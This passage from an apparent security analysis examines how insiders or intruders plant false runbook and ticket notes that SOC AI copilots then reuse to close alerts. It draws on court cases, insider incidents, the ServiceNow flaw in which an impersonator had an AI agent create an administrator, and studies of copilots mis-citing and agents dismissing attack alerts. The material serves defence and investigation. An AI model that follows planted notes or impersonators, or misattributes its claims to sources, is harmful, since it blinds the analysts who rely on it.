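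The defence could also answer the prosecutors that if an entry counted as damage merely because it was false, an employee who padded an online timesheet might be committing a federal computer crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act's access provisions narrowly, partly to avoid making ordinary workplace misconduct a crime. It also remarked that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A judge who followed that remark closely might find that the administrator's comment caused no damage.

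The Act treats an intruder on the administrator's account more harshly than an insider. The intruder had no right to log in, so two further provisions could apply to him if the note counts as damage. One covers reckless damage, and the other covers damage that causes a loss, whatever he intended. An insider with a right to be on the system commits a damage offence only if he intends the damage. If he can raise a reasonable doubt that he knew his note was false, he has a defence that the intruder lacks, so appearing mistaken can help him avoid prison as well as keep his job.

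The size of the loss also matters, since prosecutors had charged Thomas with causing losses of more than $5,000, which made the offence a felony. Deleting a false sentence costs nothing, but finding every alert that analysts or a copilot closed because of it might take weeks. A January 2026 civil case, *Moxie Pest Control v. Nielsen*, makes it easier to count that work as a loss. The Tenth Circuit held that the cost of an investigation can be a "loss" even when the victim shows no technological harm. According to a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, it was the first federal appeals court to squarely reject a requirement of technological harm. But damage is a separate element from loss, and a long investigation would not make a false comment count as damage.

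*United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* (Ambro, 2025), a Third Circuit decision, concerns a worker who kept her access after she left. She had helped a charity plan a fundraiser and turned down further work in August 2014, but the charity left her with access to a board member's email. A month later she began reading his messages and passing documents to her friend Eddings, who threatened to release thousands of them unless the charity paid. The court threw out Eddings's conviction for unauthorised access. It held that a resignation does not withdraw an employer's permission, and that the employer must act to withdraw it unless a contract or policy provides otherwise. One judge dissented.

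*Eddings* doesn't undermine the Thomas ruling, because it interprets the access provisions, which Costa had distinguished from the damage provision. Ambro agreed with the Thomas court that a person can have access without authorization, so an employer can withdraw permission with an email even if the account still works. *Eddings* matters more for former staff. In CERT's 2005 study, employers had neglected to disable access for about a quarter of the saboteurs. If one of them had resigned and then logged in to write a false note, the login alone might not be a crime in the Third Circuit. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the damage provision or another law.

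No appeals court seems to have decided whether a false statement in a runbook or ticket is damage under the Act. Under Costa's reasoning, permission to write there is not a defense, at least in the Fifth Circuit. That reasoning would probably support a conviction for deleting the essential parts of a runbook, but it is doubtful that it would support one for adding a false comment. Prosecutors would probably charge the administrator with stealing the data and use his comment as evidence that he tried to hide the theft.

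### Nickolas Sharp and the breach he helped to repair

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless equipment, and administered its Amazon cloud accounts. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he used his administrator access to download gigabytes of the company's confidential data. He also changed how long the company kept its logs, to one day according to *Ubiquiti incident* by the cloud security company Wiz. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he renamed session files to make coworkers appear responsible.

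Ubiquiti then put him on the team repairing the breach. In January 2021, while on that team, he posed as an outside attacker and sent the company an anonymous ransom note. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed "backdoor" into its systems. When the company refused, he published some of the stolen files.

By renaming the files, Sharp falsified records that investigators would ordinarily trust and tried to direct suspicion at colleagues. The administrator in CERT's case files who framed his supervisor similarly used trusted records to shift blame. Sharp was also on the team investigating his own crime, though the public record does not say how much influence he had on the team or whether he misled it in writing. He was at least in a position to learn what colleagues had found and to offer innocent explanations for it.

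Sharp had hidden his home IP address behind a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a customer's traffic through its own computers, but a brief internet outage at his home exposed the address while he was downloading the data. When the FBI searched his home in March 2021, he denied having used that VPN service before the breach was discovered. The agents had records showing that he had bought it about six months before the theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, he replied that somebody else must have used his PayPal account.

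Several days after the search, Sharp told journalists a similar story. Posing as a whistleblower who had worked on the response, he said an unidentified hacker had gained top-level access to Ubiquiti's cloud accounts. Both times, he blamed an intruder on a hijacked account for something he had done himself. Almost any insider can make that excuse, because a login record shows only which account somebody used. The investigators had the purchase record and the home address, which came from outside the systems Sharp administered. Their case would have been weaker with only the company's logs, some of which Sharp had changed.

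His account was persuasive partly because he really had worked on the response, and some journalists evidently found him credible enough to publish it. After the stories came out, Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20% in two days, which cut its market value by more than $4 billion. Other things can move a share price, so his lies may not have caused the whole fall.

Sharp pleaded guilty to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution. *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) reports that the judge rejected his claim that the theft began as an "unsanctioned security drill". In one of its test scenarios, Torq's Recall accepts a similar explanation, that in-house testers were running an exercise. Sharp gave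 his excuse after the FBI had caught him, when nobody had much reason to believe it. If he had written it in a ticket during the theft, a colleague or a copilot might well have accepted it.

According to the Justice Department, Sharp caused damage by altering log settings and other files to hide what he was doing. This suggests that prosecutors will treat some concealment as damage in itself. But because Sharp pleaded guilty, no appeals court had to decide whether renaming a file to implicate a colleague counts as damage. Shortening log retention also destroys data, so it is easier to call damage than a false comment is.

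### Ransom negotiators who worked for the extortionists

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files, often after stealing copies, and demand payment. Victims commonly hire specialist companies to investigate the attack and negotiate with the criminals. Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin worked for one such company, DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg worked for another, Sygnia.

From April 2023 Martino secretly helped the criminals behind BlackCat (Alphv) ransomware while negotiating against them for five DigitalMint clients. The criminals paid him to tell them, through a private chat channel on their platform, how much insurance each client had and how much it was prepared to pay. *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*, in American Banker, drew the details from a statement of facts that Martino had agreed with prosecutors. In September 2023, while acting for a hospitality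 company, he told the criminals that the insurer was approving only small amounts and that they should "keep denying our offers" until he learned the maximum. The company paid about $16.48 million.

The five clients paid about $75.25 million in total, from $213,000 by a medical company to $26.79 million by a nonprofit. No one knows how much less they would have paid with an honest negotiator.

The three men also carried out BlackCat attacks of their own in 2023. Goldberg broke into the victims' networks, Martin stole and encrypted the data, and Martino handled the negotiations and laundered the money. They agreed to give BlackCat's administrator 20% of any ransom. Only one victim paid, about $1.2 million. The men also caused the leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

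A federal judge sentenced Martin and Goldberg to 48 months each in spring 2026. Martino received a 70-month sentence in July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. By then, authorities had seized about $10 million of his assets, including a food truck and a fishing boat.

This case shows that a responder's role does not guarantee his loyalty. Martino's clients trusted him because an established company had assigned him to help them, and he used that position against them. They had little chance of noticing, because ransomware gangs routinely reject low offers and the refusals his leaks caused looked like ordinary bargaining. The public accounts do not describe any of the three men writing a false note or altering a log, so the case is not direct evidence of whether a false runbook would fool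 anyone.

DigitalMint fired Martino the day after the Justice Department told it about the investigation, and prosecutors did not allege that the company knew what he was doing. The Record reported in *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* that DigitalMint's negotiators must now work on cloud platforms that the company can log and audit, and that one of its founders oversees every negotiation. The company also gives its negotiators' details to the Department of Homeland Security.

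Personal oversight by a founder seems the most useful of these measures because it lets a second person question the advice a client receives. The logs would help less against a negotiator who used a private channel the company did not know about. A second person helps only if he is independent, which can be hard to arrange. Martin joined DigitalMint after the conspiracy had begun, so if the company had required a second negotiator to check Martino's work, it might have chosen Martin, his accomplice.

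### The manager who oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts

Peter Williams had more control over an investigation than Sharp is known to have had. He was an executive at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US government and selected allies, and became its general manager in October 2024. Between April 2022 and August 2025, he stole at least eight components of those tools and sold them to a Russian broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* covers the thefts and his February 2026 sentence, but not his part in the company's inquiry.

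The main public source on the Trenchant case is the reporting on Zero Day, journalist Kim Zetter's computer security site. Its article *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) drew on the statement of offence filed in court when the executive, Williams, pleaded guilty. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its software. It opened an internal inquiry, and Williams oversaw the investigator, whom the company trusted. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant gave these results to the FBI in November.

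Williams had copied the tools from the secure network onto a portable hard drive. When the FBI interviewed him in July 2025, he told the agents that a thief would most probably have used much the same method, but he did not say that he was the thief. His accurate answer probably made him look like a helpful expert.

Trenchant also fired one of Williams's subordinates after the inquiry. Zero Day later reported that, according to prosecutors, Williams stood by while the company blamed the man for what Williams himself had done. Williams had held the video call in which the company suspended the employee, and had given him a different reason, that he was suspected of also working for another company. It is unknown whether Williams steered the inquiry towards him.

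This case is the clearest example here of an insider controlling the investigation. The public record does not show that Williams wrote or dictated a false finding, and he may not have needed to, because the investigator may have reported honestly on the evidence he had while Williams, his manager, withheld the answer. If Trenchant had stored the report where a copilot could retrieve it, a check on the investigator's identity and past record would have found nothing wrong. The FBI did not have to rely on the report because it was running its own investigation, which included interviews with Trenchant's staff. In the summer of 2025 it confronted Williams with the evidence, and he confessed.

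## Incident reports on hijacked administrator and analyst accounts

Nickolas Sharp blamed an unidentified hacker for his own theft, and journalists could believe him because intruders often work through real employees' accounts. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account in the backup server example can comment on tickets and edit the server's runbook, just as the administrator could. Colleagues recognise the name on what he writes and can look back through years of honest comments under it. The account may also let him into the chat channels and calls where staff discuss an attack in progress.

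An analyst's account could be even more useful to the intruder. He could close the alert himself and write the reason, without having to persuade anyone that the company had approved the transfers. Elastic's copilot treats analysts' closing reasons as true, so a similar system would use his entry in later verdicts.

A hijacker doesn't gain the account owner's knowledge. He may not know what the staff call the server, who approves transfers or which alerts they always ignore.

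### Traitors and masqueraders

*A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* (Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, 2008) bases its review on the difference in knowledge between a malicious insider, whom it calls a traitor, and an intruder on a hijacked account, whom it calls a masquerader. A traitor knows the systems he uses every day and probably the security rules too, while a masquerader may know much less and is unlikely to know how his victim normally behaves.

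They compare the masquerader to a thief with a stolen credit card. The thief has the number but doesn't know the owner's shopping habits, so the bank can often spot him by what he buys. This method works badly against a traitor, who may behave normally throughout. At best, a profile of his past behaviour might show a subtle change, such as an administrator commenting on alerts he used to leave to others.

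Much of the research in the survey used one data set. Schonlau and colleagues had recorded 15,000 typed commands from each of 70 Unix users. They chose 50 as victims and left each victim's first 5,000 commands unchanged so that detection programs could learn the victim's habits. They mixed blocks of 100 commands from the other 20 users into the remaining 10,000, and the programs had to find these foreign blocks. Of the 11 methods the survey compares, the one that best balanced misses against false alarms missed 25% of the foreign blocks and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the victims' own. Three methods missed more than 60% of the foreign blocks.

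Even the best result would be hard to use in a SOC. If 50 administrators each produced 20 such blocks a day (a made-up figure), a 1.3% error rate would mean 13 false alarms daily. The simulated masqueraders were also ordinary users doing their own work. A real intruder might stand out more by doing something hostile, or less by trying to blend in. Each program's decision was based on 100 commands, whereas a false note may be a single sentence.

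Ben Salem and colleagues rate command records as highly suitable for catching masqueraders and as low or medium for traitors. They say these ratings are their own opinion and that no formal study had tested them. The ranking still seems right, because the method depends on the intruder being unfamiliar with the system, and a traitor already knows it.

### What each would get wrong in a note

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers can tell an intruder's operational notes from an insider's. The table shows how the distinction applies to the comment on the backup server's ticket.

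| | Intruder on the administrator's account | The administrator himself |
|---|---|---|
| Local vocabulary | May use the server's formal name where staff use a nickname, or the wrong shorthand | Writes as he always does |
| Normal exceptions | May cite a supplier the company has dropped, or an approver who has changed jobs | Picks an exception much like real ones |
| Working hours | May write while the owner is asleep or on holiday | Writes during his usual shift |
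| Login pattern | May connect from a new address or device | Uses his own computer |
| The approval | Does not exist | Does not exist |

Vocabulary is probably the easiest thing for an intruder to imitate, since the old tickets are full of examples. Unusual working hours are a weak sign that an administrator's account has been hijacked, because administrators often have to repair things at night. Exceptions are harder to fake because staff don't write all of them down, and the intruder can't tell which written ones are out of date.

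The insider and the intruder are both lying about the approval, so asking the supposed approver would catch either one. The other checks mostly catch the intruder.

### Scattered Spider on the response call

Intruders can also narrow the knowledge gap by reading and listening. Scattered Spider is a criminal group that steals data from large companies and extorts them, often after deceiving their IT help desks. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025) is a joint advisory with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in Canada, Australia and Britain. According to the advisory, members of the group phone a company to learn what a password reset requires, then make more calls to collect the details a particular employee would have to give. Finally, they pose as that employee and persuade the help desk to reset the password or move the login approvals to a device they control.

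Once inside, they search the company's SharePoint sites, where staff keep shared documents, for information on backups and instructions for logging in remotely. They also search Slack, Teams and email for discussion of their intrusion. The agencies add that members "frequently join incident remediation and response calls", probably to find out how the security team is hunting them.

An intruder on such a call can hear which questions the team is stuck on and what kind of answer would satisfy it. If the analysts are wondering whether anyone approved the nightly transfers, he could write a comment saying that someone did. This is an inference, since the advisory describes the group gathering information on these calls but not planting explanations.

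The group sometimes creates new staff identities for this purpose and supports them with fake social media profiles. A SOC could check the name against its staff list and look for a record of past work, which an invented colleague lacks. An intruder using a real administrator's account would pass both checks.

An intruder's preparation may expose him, however. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* assumes that a masquerader opens only what his victim could open, so it looks at how he searches because permissions alone won't expose him. An intruder who wants to write a convincing note about the backup server probably has reason to search for "backup server approved transfers", while an administrator who has run that server for six years has little reason to. Monitoring searches would do little to catch an administrator who is himself the attacker, because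 he already knows what to write.

### Comments on Uber's vulnerability reports

The public incident closest to a false ticket comment happened at Uber, where an intruder used an employee's account to comment on the company's vulnerability reports but did not try to deceive anyone.

Uber's *Security update* (2022) reports that an intruder probably bought a contractor's password from criminals after malware infected the contractor's own device. The intruder repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request for approval, until the contractor accepted one. The intruder then reached several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in tools including Slack, posted a message to a company-wide channel, and made some internal sites display a graphic image.

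The attacker also got into Uber's dashboard at HackerOne, a service through which outside researchers report security flaws. In a post that Security Affairs reproduced, one of those researchers, Sam Curry, wrote that someone had hacked an Uber employee's HackerOne account and was "commenting on all of the tickets". Curry had learned of the breach from a comment on a report he had submitted two years earlier, according to Vumetric's *Uber hacked, internal systems breached and vulnerability reports stolen* (2022).

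The intruder therefore had a real employee's account and could write on old reports as well as new ones. He used this access to mock the company, and people noticed at once. If he had instead added to just one report that the team had already fixed the flaw, Curry might still have objected, because he knew the flaw and had an interest in it, but no such outsider reads the backup server's ticket.

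Uber said it had found no changes to its code, but did not say whether it had checked its tickets and internal pages for false entries. Checking those takes longer than checking code because the reviewer has to know what each ticket or page should contain.

### A flaw that let outsiders act under a colleague's name

An intruder may not even need to take over an account if the ticketing software can mistake him for its owner. In January 2026 the security company AppOmni published details of such a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform on which many companies run their tickets. TechInformed describes how Aaron Costello, AppOmni's chief of security research, exploited it in a demonstration:

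1. ServiceNow's customers can connect its chatbot to outside services such as Slack. These services identified themselves with a secret password, and ServiceNow had used the same one for every customer.
2. After that, the software relied on an email address to link a conversation to a user. Anyone with the secret and an employee's address could act as that employee, without a password or a second login check.
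3. Costello then had one of the platform's AI agents create a new user with administrator permissions.

The flaw let an attacker do anything the impersonated user could do. For an administrator, that would presumably include commenting on tickets, at least where the company had given an agent that ability.

No one is known to have exploited the flaw against a customer. Red Hot Cyber's *ServiceNow AI Vulnerability CVE-2025-12420* (2026) reports that on October 30, 2025, ServiceNow fixed the flaw on most of the systems it hosts, and that the company said in January that it knew of no exploitation. CISA's entry that month in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420*, also listed none. But Costello told TechInformed that the platform's conversation logs do not show whether an impostor started a conversation. An investigator who read only those logs would blame the wrong person. Costello advised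 checking the separate transaction logs for an internet address that doesn't match the administrator's usual one.

In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* that someone had apparently abused a different ServiceNow bug to access customers' data. In July the security firm Defused reported attacks through another flaw, then issued a correction saying the activity it had captured matched a demonstration published by the flaw's discoverers. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that this activity involved systems it hosts.

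In August ServiceNow patched four more flaws, two of which could have let someone with no account change stored data. As of August 28, none of the four was in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026). These reports don't describe a false ticket, but they weaken the assumption that the name on a ticket comment identifies even the account that wrote it.

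### Employees who sell their access

Ben Salem and colleagues admit that their distinction between traitors and masqueraders is "not entirely satisfactory", because a disgruntled employee who steals a coworker's identity is both. Bribery also blurs the distinction, because it gives an outsider the help of someone who knows the organisation.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that it had dismissed an insider the month before for sharing pictures of his screen. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, an alliance of criminal groups, obtained the pictures and posted them online. Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* notes that CrowdStrike did not say whether he was an employee, a contractor or a partner.

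Unit 42 (2025), the research and incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the criminals said they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. According to The Stack, they also said he had given them login cookies, small files that keep a user signed in, but that CrowdStrike caught him before they could use the cookies. CrowdStrike said nobody had compromised its systems. The claims about the price and the cookies come from the criminals, who had a reason to make the work sound well paid because they were trying to recruit more insiders.

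SecurityWeek reported that the group first presented the pictures as proof that it had hacked CrowdStrike through a supplier. If CrowdStrike had believed this, it might have investigated the supplier and overlooked the man who took the pictures.

A stolen administrator account costs far less than the help of an insider at CrowdStrike. SpyCloud's summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches puts the price of administrator access on criminal markets at about $1,300, and ordinary access at about $700. CrowdStrike is an unusually valuable target, which may explain most of the gap, but a willing insider is also more useful than a password. He can approve the login request, tell the intruder which exceptions are normal, correct the wording of a note and confirm it if a colleague phones to check.

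Such a pair would make few of the mistakes in the table. The login might still look odd if the outsider used the cookies on his own computer. If the insider typed the note himself at his usual desk, it would look just like the rest of his work.

### How often this happens

Verizon (2026) publishes the best-known annual count of data breaches. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the latest report covers more than 31,000 incidents at many organisations between November 2024 and October 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches.

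Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that software flaws were the first way in for 31% of breaches and misused credentials for 13%. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that stolen credentials were not the most common way in. The figures cover only how an attack began, so they don't show that intruders have stopped using staff accounts. A thief who enters through a software flaw and then takes over the administrator's account is counted in the 31%.

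Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of Unit 42's investigations. That figure counts any important weakness in accounts or permissions at any stage of an attack, and includes only cases where a client hired the company, so both numbers can easily be right.

Verizon also found that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a credential leak or an infection with password-stealing malware in the year before the attack. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because larger organisations in the data had a median of 20 credential leaks a year. Many victims would therefore have had a recent leak whether or not the attackers used it.

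Insiders are harder to count, partly because surveys and breach reports measure different things. Ben Salem and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which 59% of 494 security staff reported insider incidents. Respondents counted toward that share even if they reported only one minor incident, so the figure is weak evidence of how many breaches insiders cause. It is also nearly 20 years old. Cases involving bribed insiders are hard to classify, because an investigator could reasonably record the same case as an insider incident or as stolen credentials.

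None of these counts has a category for false operational notes. Verizon does record whether an incident affected the integrity of data or systems, and Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* puts the share of incidents that did at 64%. A false runbook entry could count toward this figure, but so could many other changes, and an investigator would have to notice the entry before it could be counted.

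### When the owner denies writing the note

Signs that reveal a hijacked account but not a willing insider come mostly from the login and the activity around it. They include an unfamiliar address or device, a password reset just before the note, a newly registered device for approving logins, and searches for things the owner already knows. Scattered Spider's members register their own approval devices after taking over an account, so a new one shortly before a new exception is worth checking by phone. An address is less reliable because the group uses proxy networks to hide its location. An intruder who controls the administrator's own computer through remote access software would also appear to connect from the expected location.

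A copilot that receives only a note's text and its author's name cannot use any of these signs. The SOC would have to link each note to the login session in which it was written and keep the session records for as long as the copilot can retrieve the note.

The account's real owner can also say he didn't write the note, but he has to see it first, and he may have no reason to reopen a ticket from last spring. A SOC could message him whenever someone adds an exception in his name. The message should go somewhere other than his work email, which an intruder on his account may be reading.

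An administrator's denial that he wrote a ticket is weak evidence, because a lying administrator could make the same excuse, as Sharp did. TechInformed cites a control from the US standards agency NIST that calls for systems to protect against people falsely denying what they did. A digital signature made with a key that only the administrator holds would be better evidence than a name on a ticket, although malware on his computer might still get him to sign something he hadn't read.

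Ordinary logs may not be enough to show which user caused an event. Ben Salem and colleagues describe a project that monitored a company's internal network for over 13 months to find staff opening documents they had no need to see. At first, the researchers could not link 83% of the events to any user, and after two further tracing methods they still could not link 28.6% of those.

The SOC can deal with the note before identifying its author. The claim of approval is worthless if an intruder wrote it, and nobody is left to vouch for it if the administrator wrote it and now disowns it. In either case, the SOC can remove the copilot's access to the note and reopen every alert that analysts or the copilot closed because of it. It should also save the session records before they expire, since they may be the only evidence that clears an honest administrator.

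## How a misleading note passes for an honest mistake

Suppose the session records show that the administrator wrote the comment about the backup server himself, and every manager who could have approved the transfers denies doing so. The SOC knows who wrote the comment and that it is false. The administrator can still claim he made an honest mistake, such as misunderstanding something a manager told him in the corridor.

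A note gives its author plausible deniability when the available records cannot rule out an innocent explanation. This depends on the records as much as on the wording. The corridor story could be disproved if the manager had been on leave all month and somebody had recorded the leave.

### Five faults and their innocent explanations

The table lists five ways a note can mislead. In each case, a dishonest author and a careless one could write the same text.

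| Fault in the note | Innocent explanation | What the investigator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | The author forgot it or thought it too obvious to write down | Whether the step was ever there, and who removed it |
| Outdated instruction left in place | Nobody updated the page after a change | Whether the page's owner knew about the change |
| Exception drawn too widely | The author wanted to stop a stream of false alarms quickly | Whether a narrower exception would have worked, and whether the author knew that |
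| Wrong value | The author mistyped it or copied it from another server's page | Whether the value matches something real, and who gains from it |
| Premature "benign" closure | The analyst was in a hurry, and earlier alerts of this kind were harmless | What the analyst had looked at before closing the alert |

Version history can settle some of these questions for a runbook, but it helps much less with an outdated instruction. An administrator who knows a page has become wrong can leave it unchanged, so an investigator has no edit to find.

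### How often honest staff make these mistakes

Faulty guides are common. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) analysed 428 comments that Microsoft engineers left on 394 troubleshooting guides over four months. About 32% of the comments concerned missing information, 13% broken links, 11% incorrect or misleading content, 7% empty pages and 6.5% outdated content. These percentages don't show what proportion of Microsoft's 50,000 or more guides had faults. People also tend to comment when something has annoyed them, and 86% of the comments came with a thumbs-down.

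*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study of Microsoft guides, avoids that bias because two people independently read every line of each of the 92 guides, which came from nine teams. Unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37.4% of the faults, often because a guide did not describe the action to take. Another 27.2% were in database instructions, most often a fixed value, such as a time range, in a query that people would reuse. The researchers had picked guides that engineers used frequently, so these faults had survived many readings.

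A runbook's wording can soften even when changes are reviewed. D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026), in *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, followed one Amazon Web Services team's documentation for 17 weeks as it grew from 57 to 78 documents through 28 reviewed changes. Vague words such as "may" and "likely" became 9.7% more frequent, and the measure of direct commands fell by 23.2%. Words such as "required" and "never" also became more common, and the researchers do not treat any of these changes as a loss of quality. An investigator who finds that "check the destination" has become "the destination may need checking" therefore can't infer much from that change alone.

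The best evidence on exceptions comes from detection rules, which raise alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined 8,234 revisions made over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of these rules. Maintainers added exclusions, which stop a rule from alerting in certain circumstances, 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of the exclusions were still in force three years later. Of the exclusions based on file paths, 64.1% were so loose that a program with no special privileges could satisfy them by choosing its filename.

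Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give a backup process as a typical legitimate reason for an exclusion. They suggest that so few people revisit these decisions because staff usually review a rule after it fires, and the exclusion stops it from firing. A broad, three-year-old exclusion for a backup server would look quite ordinary in this collection, though a company's private exclusions may follow a different pattern.

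Analysts also close real attacks as harmless. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) gave ten newly recruited analysts at a commercial SOC 200 alerts in total, some from simulated attacks. Each analyst judged 80 alerts, and the researchers scored the judgements on 50 alerts that a senior analyst had labelled. On alerts that deserved escalation, the recruits were wrong in 20 of 88 judgements (23%). Recruits without a structured procedure were wrong in 15 of 44, compared with 5 of 44 for those with one.

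These were interns in a small experiment, and a senior administrator could not so easily blame a mistake on inexperience. Figures for experienced staff are harder to find. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that second-tier analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks, which would mean they miss 10–15%, but it cites only unspecified "operational data".

Calling an alert benign is also usually correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. They attributed 49% to activity with a legitimate business explanation and linked only 0.01% to successful attacks. So when an analyst reads that the company approved some transfers, that kind of explanation is normally true.

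Sometimes there is no agreed answer to check a closure against. *REFINE* (2026), which describes a system for triaging company alerts, accepts that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently because they have different information or standards. A closing note with little detail doesn't prove much about intent either. In a Cloud Security Alliance study (2025) with 148 participants, the reports of analysts working without AI lost 27% of their detail as the study went on, and their conclusions lost 20%. The study's partner, Dropzone AI, sells the product that the other group used, but it is plausible that tired people write less.

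None of these studies looked for deliberate faults, so a few could be hidden in the data. Even so, faults are common enough that a malicious author's could easily pass for honest mistakes. A SOC that opened a misconduct inquiry into every incomplete guide or wrongly closed alert would spend most of its time investigating honest colleagues.

### Advice to saboteurs in 1944

The idea of hiding sabotage among ordinary mistakes is much older than ticketing systems. The *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), issued by the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence and sabotage agency, explained how citizens of occupied Europe could hinder the enemy without special tools or training. It noted that bad decisions and uncooperative staff cause accidents and delays even in normal times. The agency wanted each saboteur to learn which faulty decisions were usual in his kind of work and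 then enlarge that "margin for error".

In its manual, the Office of Strategic Services advised saboteurs to avoid blame by choosing acts for which "large numbers of people could be responsible". A saboteur could also risk an act that pointed directly to him if he did so rarely and had a "plausible excuse". For example, a worker who dropped a wrench across an electric circuit could explain that an air raid had kept him awake the night before. He was to apologise profusely, and he could also pretend to be stupid, ignorant or overcautious.

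The manual shows that professionals thought carelessness was a good disguise, but it gives no figures on how many saboteurs escaped detection. Its readers also had an easier task in one respect, because almost any delay in an enemy factory served their purpose, while the administrator needs people to believe a specific false statement about one server.

A copilot makes it easier to follow the advice about acting rarely. A factory worker who wanted to stop the machines every night would have had to drop a wrench every night, and within a week nobody would have believed his excuse. The administrator can write one comment and let the copilot apply it whenever the alert fires. If analysts accept the copilot's verdicts, their names will be on most of the closures, so many people will appear responsible for a decision that rests on the administrator's one comment. This is an inference from how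 copilots reuse old tickets.

### What a copilot adds

A copilot seldom passes on a note word for word. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that handled tickets for the Amazon team by retrieving up to five passages from the documentation at a time and writing a structured comment. An answer built this way can combine several people's writing. Paraphrasing could also remove a wrong server nickname that might have exposed an intruder, or an honest author's "I think". This is again an inference, because D'Antonio and Xie did not test whether readers could trace a statement to its author.

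Citations only partly solve the problem. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that merely seems to fit. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They asked a model a question, picked a fact that appeared in both its answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one in the passages, and asked again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false version, and on its memory if it repeated the original.

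Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of those claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claims apart. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a much higher earlier estimate that models added up to 57% of citations after the fact.

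Abbas and colleagues used small, older open models and general-knowledge questions. A copilot has no memory of whether the company approved the transfers, so it probably got that claim from the administrator's note. It could more easily state a general point from memory, such as which network port a backup program normally uses, and cite the server's runbook for it. The runbook's author could then truthfully deny writing the sentence attributed to him, but a dishonest author could use the same denial for a sentence he wrote.

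Investigators could also plausibly blame the model itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs for AI agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agents searched the logs themselves, with no colleague's note to mislead them, and still missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They often treated an empty search result as a reason to close the alert. If a copilot like these dismissed the backup alert, many investigators would blame the copilot and not look for another cause.

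That excuse should weaken as copilots improve. In a redesigned system by Tsegai and colleagues, one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another judges the dispute. The system missed only 3.1% of the same attack alerts, but nearly all of those alerts came from two web-scanning rules, so the result may not carry over to stolen backups.

A SOC can also test the excuse by rerunning the copilot on the alert several times with the administrator's comment and several times without it. If the copilot consistently recommends closure with the comment and never without it, the comment caused the bad advice. The test, which borrows the method of Abbas and colleagues, requires the SOC to have kept the model version and the other documents the copilot read. It would not show why the administrator wrote the comment.

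### Notes that an AI agent drafted

An AI agent may have written the note. Elastic's one-button closure, for example, puts the copilot's text into a case that an analyst closes. An analyst asked to explain a false closing reason could say he only pressed the button, and might be telling the truth.

The Amazon team's agent also drafted changes to runbooks. When staff resolved a ticket, the agent compared its first assessment with the resolution they had recorded, treated any difference as a gap in the documentation, and suggested an edit. Engineers decided which suggestions became formal changes. D'Antonio and Xie report no attempt to abuse this process over 17 weeks and 232 incidents, but they did not test for one.

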